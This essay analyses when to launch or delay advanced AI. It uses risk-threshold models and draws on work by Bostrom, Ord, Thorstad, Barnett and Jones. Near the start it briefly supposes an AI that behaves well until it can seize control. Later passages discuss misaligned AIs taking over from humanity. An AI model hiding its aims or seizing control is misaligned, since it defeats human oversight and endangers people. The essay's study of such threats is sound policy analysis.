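Some dangers are hard to find without deployment. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether one model follows instructions, but it is harder to predict what happens when millions of people rely on it, or when thousands of copies interact with systems built by other companies. Researchers learn little about such effects during a pause in deployment, but they can learn more during a pause on training stronger models, because they can keep observing the models already in use.

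A limited release is useful if small failures give warning of large ones. Developers can learn from a model that would eventually seize control if it first makes clumsy attempts that people can stop. But if it behaves well until it can succeed, the first clear evidence may be the catastrophe itself. Wider use would then increase the danger without revealing the problem in time, and researchers would have to rely on methods that don't need deployment, such as examining what happens inside the model.

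Even perfect information has no value if it can't change the decision. Suppose a system's launch risk is equally likely to be 2 or 60 percent, and the background hazard is 1 percent a year. A year of tests would reveal which launch risk figure is correct. If it is 60 percent, nine more years of work would lower it to 20 percent.

| Policy | Chance of a successful launch |
|---|---|
| Launch now | 69% |
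| Test for a year, then launch whatever the result | 68% |
| Wait ten years whatever the result | 81% |
| Test for a year, then launch if the risk is 2%, or work nine more years if it is 60% | 85% |

A decision-maker who would launch whatever the tests showed should skip the year of testing, because it adds risk without changing the decision. Waiting for the results helps only if the decision-maker is willing to delay nine more years after a bad one, even with a finished system and a great deal of money already spent.

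They must also be able to stop. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for "building the brakes", or creating the ability to restrain AI in case stronger evidence shows that this is necessary. This preparation has to come before the evidence, because if governments start designing inspections and agreements only after a worrying test, developers may launch before the rules are ready.

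A decision-maker can also fail to act on good news. Bostrom notes that people may postpone a frightening step each time its date arrives, even if they sincerely planned to take it. In the example, someone who learns that the risk is only 2 percent but still waits ten years gives up the whole benefit of the tests. Either mistake would be easier to notice if the decision-maker had set conditions for launching and for waiting before the results arrived.

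## What a year of delay costs if the long-run future counts fully

Most of the thresholds so far include only one harm from delay, the risk that something destroys humanity in the meantime. They leave out the fact that delay also postpones whatever good advanced AI might bring. On the impersonal view, which counts people who may live in the future as much as people alive now, leaving this out is almost correct, provided humanity can expect a very long future.

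### Astronomical waste

*Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom's 2003 paper, argues that delaying technological progress loses potential lives, because a technologically mature civilisation could settle other star systems and support an enormous number of good lives. Even on his most conservative assumptions, each second of delay loses a hundred trillion potential lives. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want as much total well-being as possible, should still put safety before speed, because a catastrophe would lose the whole future, while a delay loses only a tiny fraction of it.

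Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. If humanity's future could last a billion years, starting it a year later would lose one billionth of it. Lowering the chance of reaching that future by one percentage point would be equivalent to losing one hundredth of it, or 10 million years. By this reasoning, Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

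The exchange rate leaves out the risk of a catastrophe during the wait. Even at the natural extinction rate of 1 in 870,000 a year, humanity would have only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of surviving for ten million years. At Ord's background hazard of 0.09 percent a year, raising the chance of a good outcome from 90 to 91 percent justifies waiting about 12 years. For someone who accepts Bostrom's argument, almost all the harm from a year's delay therefore comes from the background hazard b, which matters nearly a million times more than the lost time.

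One critic of pausing AI wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that a five-year delay would be a mistake if it lowered existential risk by only 0.001 percentage points, and gave this as a reason to discount the future at least slightly. At Bostrom's exchange rate, that reduction would justify 10,000 years of delay. But one can reject the delay without discounting, because five more years at Ord's background hazard add about 0.45 percentage points of risk, 450 times what the delay removes. The critic also wrote that a reduction of 10 percentage points would make the case for a pause much stronger, and two people replied that they expected a five-year pause to reduce risk by about that much or more. The critic and the two respondents disagreed mainly about how much safety work would achieve during a pause, and much less about ethics.

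### Whether delay moves the end of the story

Toby Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) asks whether lost time matters at all. Ord draws humanity's history as a curve of value per year, so the area under it is the total value. Advancing progress by a year moves the rest of the curve a year earlier, and the effect on the total depends on when humanity ends.

Suppose a year at today's level is worth 1 and a year at the highest level humanity will reach is worth 100. If progress stands still for a year and humanity's end date is fixed, people get one more year at today's level and one fewer at the highest level, a loss of 99. If the end also comes a year later, perhaps because a future technology causes it, people keep all their years at the highest level and gain a year worth 1. Ord thinks we know too little about how humanity will end to assume that faster progress is good in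 the long run, and suggests paying more attention to which kinds of progress come first.

In the launch model, a constant post-peril hazard s gives survivors an expected 1/s years whenever the launch happens. The end moves with the launch, so the lost time costs nothing. If humanity must instead end L years from now whatever it does, waiting is worthwhile only while

−p′/(1 − p) > b + 1/L

The last term is negligible for a future of a billion years, but for a future of a thousand years it is 0.1 percent a year, about as large as b. So lost time matters on the impersonal view if the future is short and its end date is fixed.

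### Thorstad's simple model

In a later paper, Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving a hundred million lives. Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* gives this as an example of how highly some authors value such reductions. The figure implies at least 10^16 future lives, which humanity can expect only if it survives for a very long time.

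Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, tests that assumption with a model he takes from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same chance, c, of ending in extinction. A century adds its value only if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future, V, is then

V = (1 − c) × (v + V)

because a surviving humanity gets this century's value and then faces the same prospects again. Solving for V gives v(1 − c)/c. At a risk of 20 percent a century, the whole future is worth four centuries, and at 0.1 percent it is worth 999.

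Now suppose that someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × c. Survival is worth v + V, which equals v/c, so the value of the action is

f × c × v/c = f × v

If the risk is the same every century, the value of removing a given fraction of this century's risk doesn't depend on how high the risk is. At 20 percent a century, removing a tenth of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is a tenth of a century. At 2 percent, it raises the chance by only 0.2 points, but survival is worth fifty centuries, so the gain is the same. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one century.

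People who think the risk is high therefore can't use that belief to show that reducing the risk is overwhelmingly important. If each century has ten billion lives and a 20 percent risk, reducing the risk by Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point would save about 500 expected lives instead of a hundred million.

Thorstad also tests more generous assumptions in *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper. If each century is worth more than the last by a constant amount, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth half a century when the risk is 20 percent per century, and 50 centuries when it is 0.2 percent. If value grows with the square of time, the figures are 4.5 and 49,950 centuries. Growth makes reducing risk more valuable, but mostly when the risk is already low. If value doesn't grow and the risk is 20 percent per century, removing a tenth of the risk in every future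 century is worth only five-ninths of a century.

### How a time of perils restores the value

A time of perils changes the result. Suppose the risk stays at c for N centuries and then drops to a low level, ℓ, for good. Once humanity is safe, its future is worth V_safe = v(1 − ℓ)/ℓ. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is now worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − c)^N] + f × c × (1 − c)^(N−1) × V_safe

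The first part is the gain during the perils, which is at most one century. The second part is the extra chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future. The table shows the value, in centuries, of removing a tenth of this century's risk if c is 20 percent.

| Post-peril risk per century | Approximate annual hazard | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
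|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 1 in a million | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The period of high risk has to be short because surviving this century achieves little if humanity will probably die out in a later one. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces it every day for a year. The first should spend a lot on surviving the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and should try to enjoy the time left.

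Many people who worry about AI expect the danger to be over within a century. The length of the dangerous period is therefore less of a difficulty for their view than the need for a very low annual risk afterward. Even at a risk of one in 10,000 a year, humanity's chance of lasting another million years is about 4 in 10^44.

### Reasons to expect the hazard to fall

Risk would have to fall 200-fold to go from 20 percent a century to 0.1 percent. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wise enough to manage its technology. Thorstad finds this too vague, so he asks how much uniting under a world government would help. If a country with 5 percent of the world's population joined one, the new government would be responsible for 20 times as many people, so its reason to prevent extinction would be 20 times as strong. The increase would be smaller for India and China, which each have more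 than 15 percent. Thorstad thinks even a twentyfold increase falls far short of what is needed. Humanity might also become more patient, but he expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are.

Growing wealth could lower the hazard by making people more willing to pay for safety, as in the model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner. Thorstad, responding to an early draft by Aschenbrenner, objects that money and labour don't always buy safety. Technology that can deflect a large asteroid away from the Earth could also be used to send one towards it, and Ord has argued against developing it for this reason. Safety is also a global public good, so each country would rather leave the cost to others.

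Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are unlikely to strike two worlds in quick succession. But Ord puts all natural risks at only 1 in 10,000 for the coming century, out of a total existential risk of 1 in 6. An engineered virus or a hostile AI could probably reach a colony on Mars. Settlements many light years apart would be better protected, but Thorstad expects them to take many millennia, which is too late to help if the time of perils is short.

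AI itself might end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single system that could manage every other threat. Thorstad mentions this possibility in a footnote but leaves it aside because answering it would raise too many questions about AI for one paper. His replies therefore don't address the mechanism that matters most in a debate about delaying AI.

Thorstad's objections show that the arguments for a large drop in hazard are incomplete, but they don't show that the drop won't happen. In 2022 he called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false", while the later version more cautiously describes the arguments for it as inconclusive.

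Even a small chance that risk will drop gives survival a large expected value, because the future could then be very long. Suppose someone gives a 1 percent chance to a two-century time of perils followed by a risk of one in a million a year, and otherwise expects a 20 percent risk every century forever. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 1.7 centuries, 17 times its value without that chance. But nearly all of that value comes from the 1 percent chance, and the total would fall to 0.26 centuries if the chance were 0.1 percent. Nobody has evidence precise enough to choose between a 1 percent and a 0.1 percent chance.

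### The consequence for delay

The value of the future affects the break-even rule only when delay does harm besides any effect on humanity's chance of survival, such as slowing medical progress.

Suppose a year of delay raises the chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points after subtracting the risk from waiting. If survivors can expect 500 years at today's level of well-being, this gain is worth half a year of human life. If the yearly risk after the dangerous period is one in 100,000, survivors can expect about 100,000 years, and the gain is worth about 100 years. Someone who thinks the other losses from delay equal one year of human life should reject the delay in the first case and accept it in the second. An advocate of delay who relies on the vast value of the future to outweigh those losses therefore has to defend the claim that the later risk will be low.

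If superintelligence would reduce most other risks, as *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues, then b includes the danger those risks pose during the extra years without it.

If the hazard won't fall even with AI, there is also less reason to hurry. Doubts about the time of perils therefore weaken both the argument that safety is enormously valuable and the argument that delay postpones it.

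### Adding a discount rate

Someone can care about future people and still give later benefits less weight. An annual discount rate of r reduces the value of a benefit by about a fraction r for each year it is postponed. Even a small rate compounds to a very large reduction over long periods. *The discount rate is not zero* calculates that at 1 percent a year, the welfare of a million people living 1,500 years from now counts for less than a third as much as the welfare of one person today.

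Discounting makes delay more expensive. Suppose a successful launch of advanced AI has a value of G at the time it happens. After a wait of T years, its expected value today is

e^(−bT) × e^(−rT) × (1 − p(T)) × G

The discount rate r has the same effect on the decision as the background hazard b. If the years before the launch count for little, waiting is worthwhile only while −p′/(1 − p) > b + r, where p is the launch risk. The launch threshold, which is b/(b + k) in Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, becomes (b + r)/(b + r + k), where k is the yearly rate at which research lowers the launch risk.

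The table uses a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year and a launch risk that falls by 10 percent a year. The last column applies to the earlier example of a dangerous period, where the cumulative hazard is 0.4 and falls by 5 percent with each year of research.

| Discount rate | b + r | Highest launch risk worth accepting | Best delay before the dangerous period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 1% | 60 years |
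| 0.1% | 0.2% | 2% | 46 years |
| 1% | 1.1% | 10% | 12 years |
| 3% | 3.1% | 24% | No delay |

A discount rate of 1 percent shortens the best delay by four-fifths, even though b hasn't changed. But this adjustment is too large if life before the launch is also good, because people lose little by postponing a good year if they have another good year in its place. If a year after the launch is worth ten times a year before it, the launch threshold at a 1 percent discount rate is about 9 percent. If it is worth twice as much, the threshold is 5.4 percent. If the two are worth the same, the threshold is 0.9 percent, slightly lower than with no discounting.

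The reason for the discount matters too. Many philosophers reject pure time preference, the view that a benefit counts for less simply because it comes later. Others discount the future because people may not survive to enjoy it, but b and s already include that uncertainty, so adding Stern's 0.1 percent to b would count the same danger twice. Thorstad points out that high existential risk greatly reduces the expected value of the distant future even without time preference. The critic of a five-year delay also argued, correctly, that predictions become less reliable further ahead, but this applies to the promised benefits of AI as well as to the gains in safety.

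### The possible value of an AI-run future

All these calculations count an AI takeover as the loss of everything valuable. Matthew Barnett, who has argued on the Effective Altruism Forum against delaying AI, thinks this assumption isn't utilitarian. He says people who favor delay usually start from astronomical waste, add that more safety research would reduce the existential risk from AI, and conclude that reducing this risk matters far more than any benefit people lose by waiting.

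Barnett objects that AI differs from the other threats people apply this reasoning to. A huge asteroid could destroy all complex life and leave nobody to build a civilisation. AIs that killed or displaced humanity could build one, and their lives might have value. He thinks the extinction of all intelligent life from Earth, including AIs, is extremely unlikely in the next century. A utilitarian who gives equal weight to equal well-being can't treat an AI-run future as worthless just because its inhabitants aren't human. He concludes that the usual case for delay relies on a preference for the human species.

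He accepts that a utilitarian could still favour delay, for example because AIs might not be conscious or because misaligned AI might cause immense suffering. But he objects that advocates rarely defend these claims, and that many of them hold theories of consciousness under which AIs could well be conscious. He also agrees that human extinction would be a disaster for the people alive at the time.

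The launch model can show how much this matters. Let a be the value of an AI-run future as a fraction of the value of a human-run one. A launch with risk p is then worth 1 − (1 − a)p. If the other catastrophes that could happen during the wait would leave no AI civilisation behind, the launch threshold becomes

p* = b/[(1 − a) × (b + k)]

With b at 0.1 percent and k at 10 percent, the threshold is about 1 percent if an AI-run future is worthless. It rises to 2 percent if that future is worth half as much as a human one, and to 10 percent if it is worth nine-tenths as much. It falls to about 0.5 percent if an AI-run future would be as bad as a human one would be good. A utilitarian should accept a launch however high the risk only if a, the value of an AI-run future relative to a human one, is above 0.99, or above about 0.91 if b is 1 percent.

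Barnett's argument therefore defeats the case for delay in this model only if an AI-run future is worth nearly as much as a human one on average. He thinks nobody has good evidence either way, and that an AI civilisation might be far better or far worse than ours. His critics reply that ignorance about AI doesn't make the two futures equally good in expectation. They argue that human generations share many values because they share genes and culture, and that AIs may share far fewer. Barnett answers that human data and training will shape future AIs, so they will be very different from minds chosen at random.

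That answer is weaker for AIs that take over. A takeover would probably mean that training had failed to give them the values their developers wanted, so AIs in general are a poor guide to the ones that would control the future. Some critics also doubt that AIs will have feelings or preferences that matter morally. Even if a conscious AI civilisation would be as good as a human one, a 50 percent chance that the AIs aren't conscious lowers a to 0.5 and the launch threshold to about 2 percent.

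A utilitarian also has a reason to wait that doesn't depend on preferring humans. If people later learn that AIs can have excellent lives, they can still create many such AIs or give AIs more control. If AIs take over first and turn out to have no experiences, it may be impossible to reverse the takeover. This argument holds only if there is a real prospect of learning during the delay whether AIs can have good lives, and if people are willing to act on the answer.

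Other replies defend delay but concede much of Barnett's point. One reader said they valued human civilisation more than an AI civilisation that had killed everyone. Another thought that people alive today have obligations to the next generations, and no right to give away their influence. Both are understandable reasons to delay AI, but neither follows from the aim of maximising well-being impartially.

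### How much risk to accept for a year

In a forum exchange about pausing AI, one participant would accept an existential risk of about 0.1 percent to avoid a year of delay. Another called this very aggressive and doubted that any government would knowingly accept it to get advanced AI a year sooner. This second participant guessed that society would accept closer to 0.01 percent.

Much of the disagreement arose because they were counting different things. The 0.1 percent included the chance that a war, pandemic or other shock would interrupt a careful, government-led delay and leave AI development under worse management. The participant who proposed the figure put the chance of such a shock at around 1 percent a year. If a shock lowered the chance of a good outcome by ten percentage points on average, this risk alone would lower that chance by 0.1 percentage points for each year of waiting.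 The objector had read the figure as simply the extra risk worth accepting for a year of AI's benefits, but agreed that 0.1 percent made sense if it included the risk of shocks.

If the only harm from delay were the deaths of people whom AI might have saved, the same participant would accept a year of delay to reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by just 0.002 percentage points. About 0.7 percent of the world's population dies each year, so the participant is treating an existential catastrophe as roughly 350 times as bad as the death of everyone alive.

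| Basis for the exchange rate | Risk accepted to avoid one year of delay | Delay worth accepting to remove one percentage point of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's lost time, for a future of a billion years | 0.0000001% | 10 million years |
| Forum proposal, counting only deaths during the delay | 0.002% | 500 years |
| Forum estimate of what society would accept | 0.01% | 100 years |
| Forum proposal, including outside shocks | 0.1% | 10 years |

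The highest of these rates, 0.1 percent a year, is close to Ord's background hazard of 0.09 percent, but it mostly reflects shocks that humanity would survive. A planner who has already included such shocks in b shouldn't add the 0.1 percent again.

The participant who proposed 0.1 percent also suspected that people judge the same trade differently depending on what they see as normal. A government might refuse to speed AI up by a year if that added 0.1 percent risk, and also refuse to slow it down by a year to remove the same risk. Governments have tolerated large risks from nuclear weapons that they could apparently have reduced with some sacrifice, so their behavior is a poor guide to what they would choose if they compared the options directly.

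## What delay costs people alive today

On the impersonal view, a year of delay does harm mainly because a catastrophe might happen during that year. People who count only the interests of those already alive have a much stronger reason to hurry, because about 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and old age, and a superintelligent system might learn to prevent most of those deaths. The break-even rule still applies, but the hazard of waiting is now the ordinary death rate, which is far higher than the background hazard of 0.1 percent a year used in most of the examples so far.

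### Launching now or never

The simplest model in Bostrom's 2026 paper compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of just over 30. If the launch succeeds, medicine stops ageing, and everyone then dies at the rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

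(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life after the launch were also twice as good.

Bostrom's model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, as he told a reader who mistook 97 percent for a risk he considered acceptable. It doesn't account for how the extra years are distributed or whether people value the thousandth year as much as the fiftieth. At a risk of 96 percent, for example, average life expectancy rises from 40 years to 56, but in 24 cases out of 25 everyone dies at once. The model also leaves out the option of waiting until the risk is lower.

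The same reader objected that the calculation trades many lives for a few very long ones. In a footnote, Bostrom lets x stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A launch that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years then scores the same as one with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone and a 3 percent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years. The reader thought almost everybody would find the certain deaths horrifying. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer them to the gamble, because the survivors could have descendants.

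He answered that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same. The version in which the deaths are certain also leaves people with extremely unequal lives, which matters to egalitarians. Someone might judge the two cases differently for these reasons, but they don't show that average life expectancy is a good guide to either.

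### Choosing the date

If people can wait while safety improves, the launch threshold derived earlier, (b − s)/(b + k), applies with death rates in place of the hazards to humanity:

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

Here m₀ is the death rate before the launch, 1/40 or 2.5 percent a year, and m₁ is the rate after a successful one, 1/1,400 or 0.07 percent a year. If research lowers the launch risk by 10 percent a year, the threshold is 0.0243/0.125, or about 19 percent. At that level, another year of research lowers the risk by 1.9 percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people die during the year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived a launch. The two effects nearly cancel, and the year of life people gain by waiting makes up the small difference.

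With only a background hazard of 0.1 percent, the threshold was about 1 percent. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* calls it surprising that taking a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity. Counting the deaths of people alive today makes taking a far larger risk look rational.

The formula in Bostrom's Appendix A gives the best delay directly:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

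The launch risk today is p₀. The rate r is −ln(1 − g), where g is the fraction of the risk that a year of research removes. If g is 10 percent, r is 0.105 and the exact threshold is 18.6 percent. A system with a 20 percent risk should therefore launch after 8.1 months, which matches his Table 3. The second column below comes from the formula, and the others come from his table.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Highest launch risk worth accepting | Wait from 20% | From 50% | From 80% | From 99% |
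|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | None | None | None | Never launch |
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | None | 58.1 years |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

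One cell of the original table appears to be wrong. For a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, it lists 14.3 years, the same as for an 80 percent risk, but the formula gives 31.4 years.

As in the earlier launch model, very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If a 50 percent risk falls by 1 percent a year, the first year of waiting reduces it by half a percentage point, while 2.5 percent of people die. If the risk falls by 90 percent a year, it drops from 50 to 1 percent in 1.7 years, leaving little for further research to remove.

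The model does not imply postponing the launch forever, even though people alive at any later date would again have about 40 years left. The threshold stays constant while the launch risk falls towards it, so after one year, a three-year wait has become a two-year wait.

The threshold depends on whether superintelligence would stop ageing, but only slightly on how long people would live afterwards. With progress at 10 percent a year, it is 15 percent if a successful launch lets people live another 200 years, 18.6 percent if they live another 1,400, and about 19 percent if they never die. If a successful launch only raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the threshold is 6.4 percent, and developers should wait almost 11 years to launch a system with a 20 percent risk. Some readers also doubted that everyone would receive the anti-ageing treatment. If a tenth of people lived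 another 1,400 years and the rest another 40, the threshold would be about 15 percent.

Others thought failure could be worse than death, for instance if whoever controlled the AI kept everyone else in permanent servitude. If a failed launch were as bad as a successful one is good, the threshold would halve.

The constant death rate is a more serious weakness. A rate of 1/40 gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it implies that 2.5 percent of people die in the first year, when the real figure is about 0.7 percent. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so far fewer of them would die during a short delay than the model implies. With the real death rate, the risk threshold for waiting one more year is about 6 percent instead of 19. The threshold would rise as today's population grew older, but a system with a 20 percent risk would still be worth delaying for several years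 instead of eight months.

### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

In this model, discounting the future favours a later launch, although it usually makes people more impatient. The benefit of launching is mostly extra centuries of life, which are worth less when discounted, while the risk of dying at launch is immediate. A discount rate of 3 percent a year also lowers the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching, from 97 to 44 percent.

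The next table shows how the best delay changes in Bostrom's results when the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year.

| Assumptions | Wait from 20% | From 50% | From 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 5% discount rate | 3.8 years | 12.5 years | 16.9 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after the launch | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
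| The same, with risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting has a much larger effect when safety research is slow. If a 50 percent risk falls by 0.1 percent a year, the best policy is to launch at once without discounting, but to wait 142 years with a 3 percent discount rate. By the model's figures, fewer than 3 percent of the people alive today would still be living by then, so for almost all of them this amounts to never launching.

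If life after the launch would be better as well as longer, waiting postpones the improvement. When the improvement is large enough, a higher discount rate shortens the best wait. At a starting risk of 50 percent, raising the rate from 1.5 to 5 percent shortens the best wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years if life becomes twice as good, but lengthens it from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life is no better. This explains why discounting raised the launch threshold in the impersonal calculation, which gave little weight to the years before the launch.

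As before, a better life after launch can justify only a limited amount of risk. At a 3 percent discount rate, with safety improving by 10 percent a year, the threshold never exceeds 34 percent, even if that life is infinitely good.

Bostrom then allows for people who value each extra year less than the one before. He assumes the value of a life is proportional to its length (adjusted for quality and discounting) raised to the power of 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. Without discounting, a life of 1,400 years is then worth about 14 times as much as one of 40 years, rather than 35 times. This makes the best launch date about a year and a half later in most of the cases above.

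The adjustment is probably too small. He observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. An exponent of 0.74 rules out that bet, but it still justifies taking a 40 percent chance of immediate death in exchange for twice as many years, which most people would surely refuse. The studies behind the estimate covered lives of ordinary length, so they are weak evidence of how people would value a thousand years.

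### Jones's choice between growth and survival

"The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, models a related choice. A utilitarian planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction each year it runs. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and the planner tolerates far more risk if AI also lowers death rates.

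A simple version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, that each year of running it carries a 1 percent risk of extinction, and that consumption otherwise stays constant. Let v be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, and suppose it is 6 today. Another year of AI raises consumption by a tenth and puts all future welfare at a risk of one in a hundred. The planner should stop when

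v = growth rate/extinction risk = 0.10/0.01 = 10

As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and gain less from extra consumption. How fast it rises depends on γ, the curvature of utility.

| Curvature of utility, γ | Best running time | Growth in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2.4% |

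When γ is 1, a 10 percent rise in consumption is worth as much to the rich as to the poor, so the planner keeps accepting a risk of extinction for decades. When γ is 2, even unlimited wealth would make a year of life only one-sixth better than it is today, so the planner would accept at most a 14 percent chance of extinction to get it, however quickly it came.

Longer lives don't run into this limit, because they add years rather than raising consumption within the same lifetime. If AI doubled people's remaining years without making any of them better, a planner who valued all those years equally would accept an extinction risk of up to 50 percent. So a planner who would accept very little risk for economic growth can still accept a large risk for medicine. The high thresholds in Bostrom's models come mostly from longer lives, and someone who expected superintelligence to bring wealth but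 no cure for ageing would have a much weaker reason to hurry.

### The old, the sick and the poor

Averages also hide conflicts between people. Suppose again that the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year and that nobody discounts the future. The formula gives a threshold of 48 percent for someone with 10 years left to live on average, and 13 percent for someone with 60 years left. If the risk is 50 percent today, the first person should want to launch in about four months and the second in almost 13 years.

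People with a low quality of life also have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom concludes that giving priority to the worse off favors an earlier launch than counting everyone's interests equally, though he doesn't calculate how much earlier. He also finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, because being younger doesn't fully make up for their shorter life expectancy.

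However, the old aren't obviously worse off than the young. They have fewer years left, but they have already had more. Bostrom tests this with a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50. If there is only one dose, he thinks it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just for having lived less so far. He prefers to compare total lifespans or the years people have left.

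On another view, a life is complete at about seventy, and further years add little. This would favour a much later launch, because the young could lose the chance of a full life while the old have little to gain. Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but it doesn't show whether they would still value it after several centuries.

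### Longer lives without superintelligence

The case for hurrying assumes that people will otherwise die at the usual rate. If better medicine halved the death rate before the launch, the threshold at 10 percent progress would fall from 19 to 10 percent, and the best wait for a starting risk of 50 percent would rise from 9.4 to 15.3 years.

Bostrom tests a more extreme case, in which the death rate drops to 1/1,400 as soon as AGI exists. He uses his model that assumes a burst of safety progress at that point. If AGI exists now and the discount rate is 3 percent, the best pause rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years for a system with a 50 percent risk, and from 6.3 to 18 years for one with an 80 percent risk. At a discount rate of 1.5 percent, the best pause for the system with an 80 percent risk is almost 34 years.

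Treatments that slow aging could justify a longer delay even before they exist. If people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to launch in 50 years. Spending those 50 years on safety work would then carry a lower risk of death than waiting 10 years does now.

One reader complained that the paper never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although it models the speed of safety progress in detail. The omission matters because most of the main results leave out any chance that medicine will improve without AGI. In the discussion, the author agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to launch later, but thought it had been slow so far. He hoped that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he saw as another reason for any pause to come late.

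He was less hopeful about cryonics, freezing people after death in case later technology can revive them. He thought existing methods might already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone uses them.

### Children, future generations and consent

People rarely care only about their own lifespan. Bostrom accepts that a grandmother may want a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have more years to lose. But the grandchildren may want an earlier launch for her sake, and he expects the two effects to roughly cancel out.

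This covers only affection between people already alive. Several readers pointed out that people also want the world to go on after them, and one wrote that many want to live in a world they can understand. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom raises the same objection and says the analysis leaves out his own concern for future generations. This disagreement is easy to miss because "interests" can be read in two ways. If existing people's interests include everything they want, counting only existing people still gives some weight to their descendants. The models, however, count only the length and quality of existing people's own lives.

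Even a modest concern for later generations can change the launch date considerably. A reader suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for everyone who comes after them. The table applies this assumption to a launch risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, without discounting. The last column assumes a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year.

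| Wait before the launch | Launch risk | Life expectancy of people alive today | Humanity's chance of a successful launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 700 years | 50% |
| 8.8 years (best for people alive today) | 32% | 774 years | 68% |
| 21.7 years (a tenth less life expectancy) | 16% | 697 years | 82% |
| 40 years | 6% | 507 years | 90% |

People alive today would halve the launch risk by giving up a tenth of their expected years, and they would still do almost as well as if the launch had happened at once. A further delay to 40 years would be much worse for them, because in this model 63 percent would die before the launch.

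Bostrom planned to analyse the impersonal view as well but left it for later work, which he warns may never appear. In reply to critics, he wrote that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, like a faction in a parliament. He said philosophers often work out what a single position implies. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future generations, and often leave them with debts. A critic answered that governments also plan to keep nuclear waste contained for centuries, and that caring less about the future is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

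Haggstrom isn't satisfied with the distinction between analysis and advice. He reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing ahead and thinks its disclaimers let Bostrom deny responsibility for conclusions that policymakers may take literally. He is especially alarmed that the paper can support an immediate launch at a 95 percent risk of catastrophe. In the basic timing model, this happens only if safety research makes no progress and people don't discount the future. With a 3 percent discount rate, the recommendation for the same system is never to launch. His worry about policymakers taking the conclusions literally is more convincing, because readers may remember the comparison with life-saving surgery but forget how many assumptions it needs.

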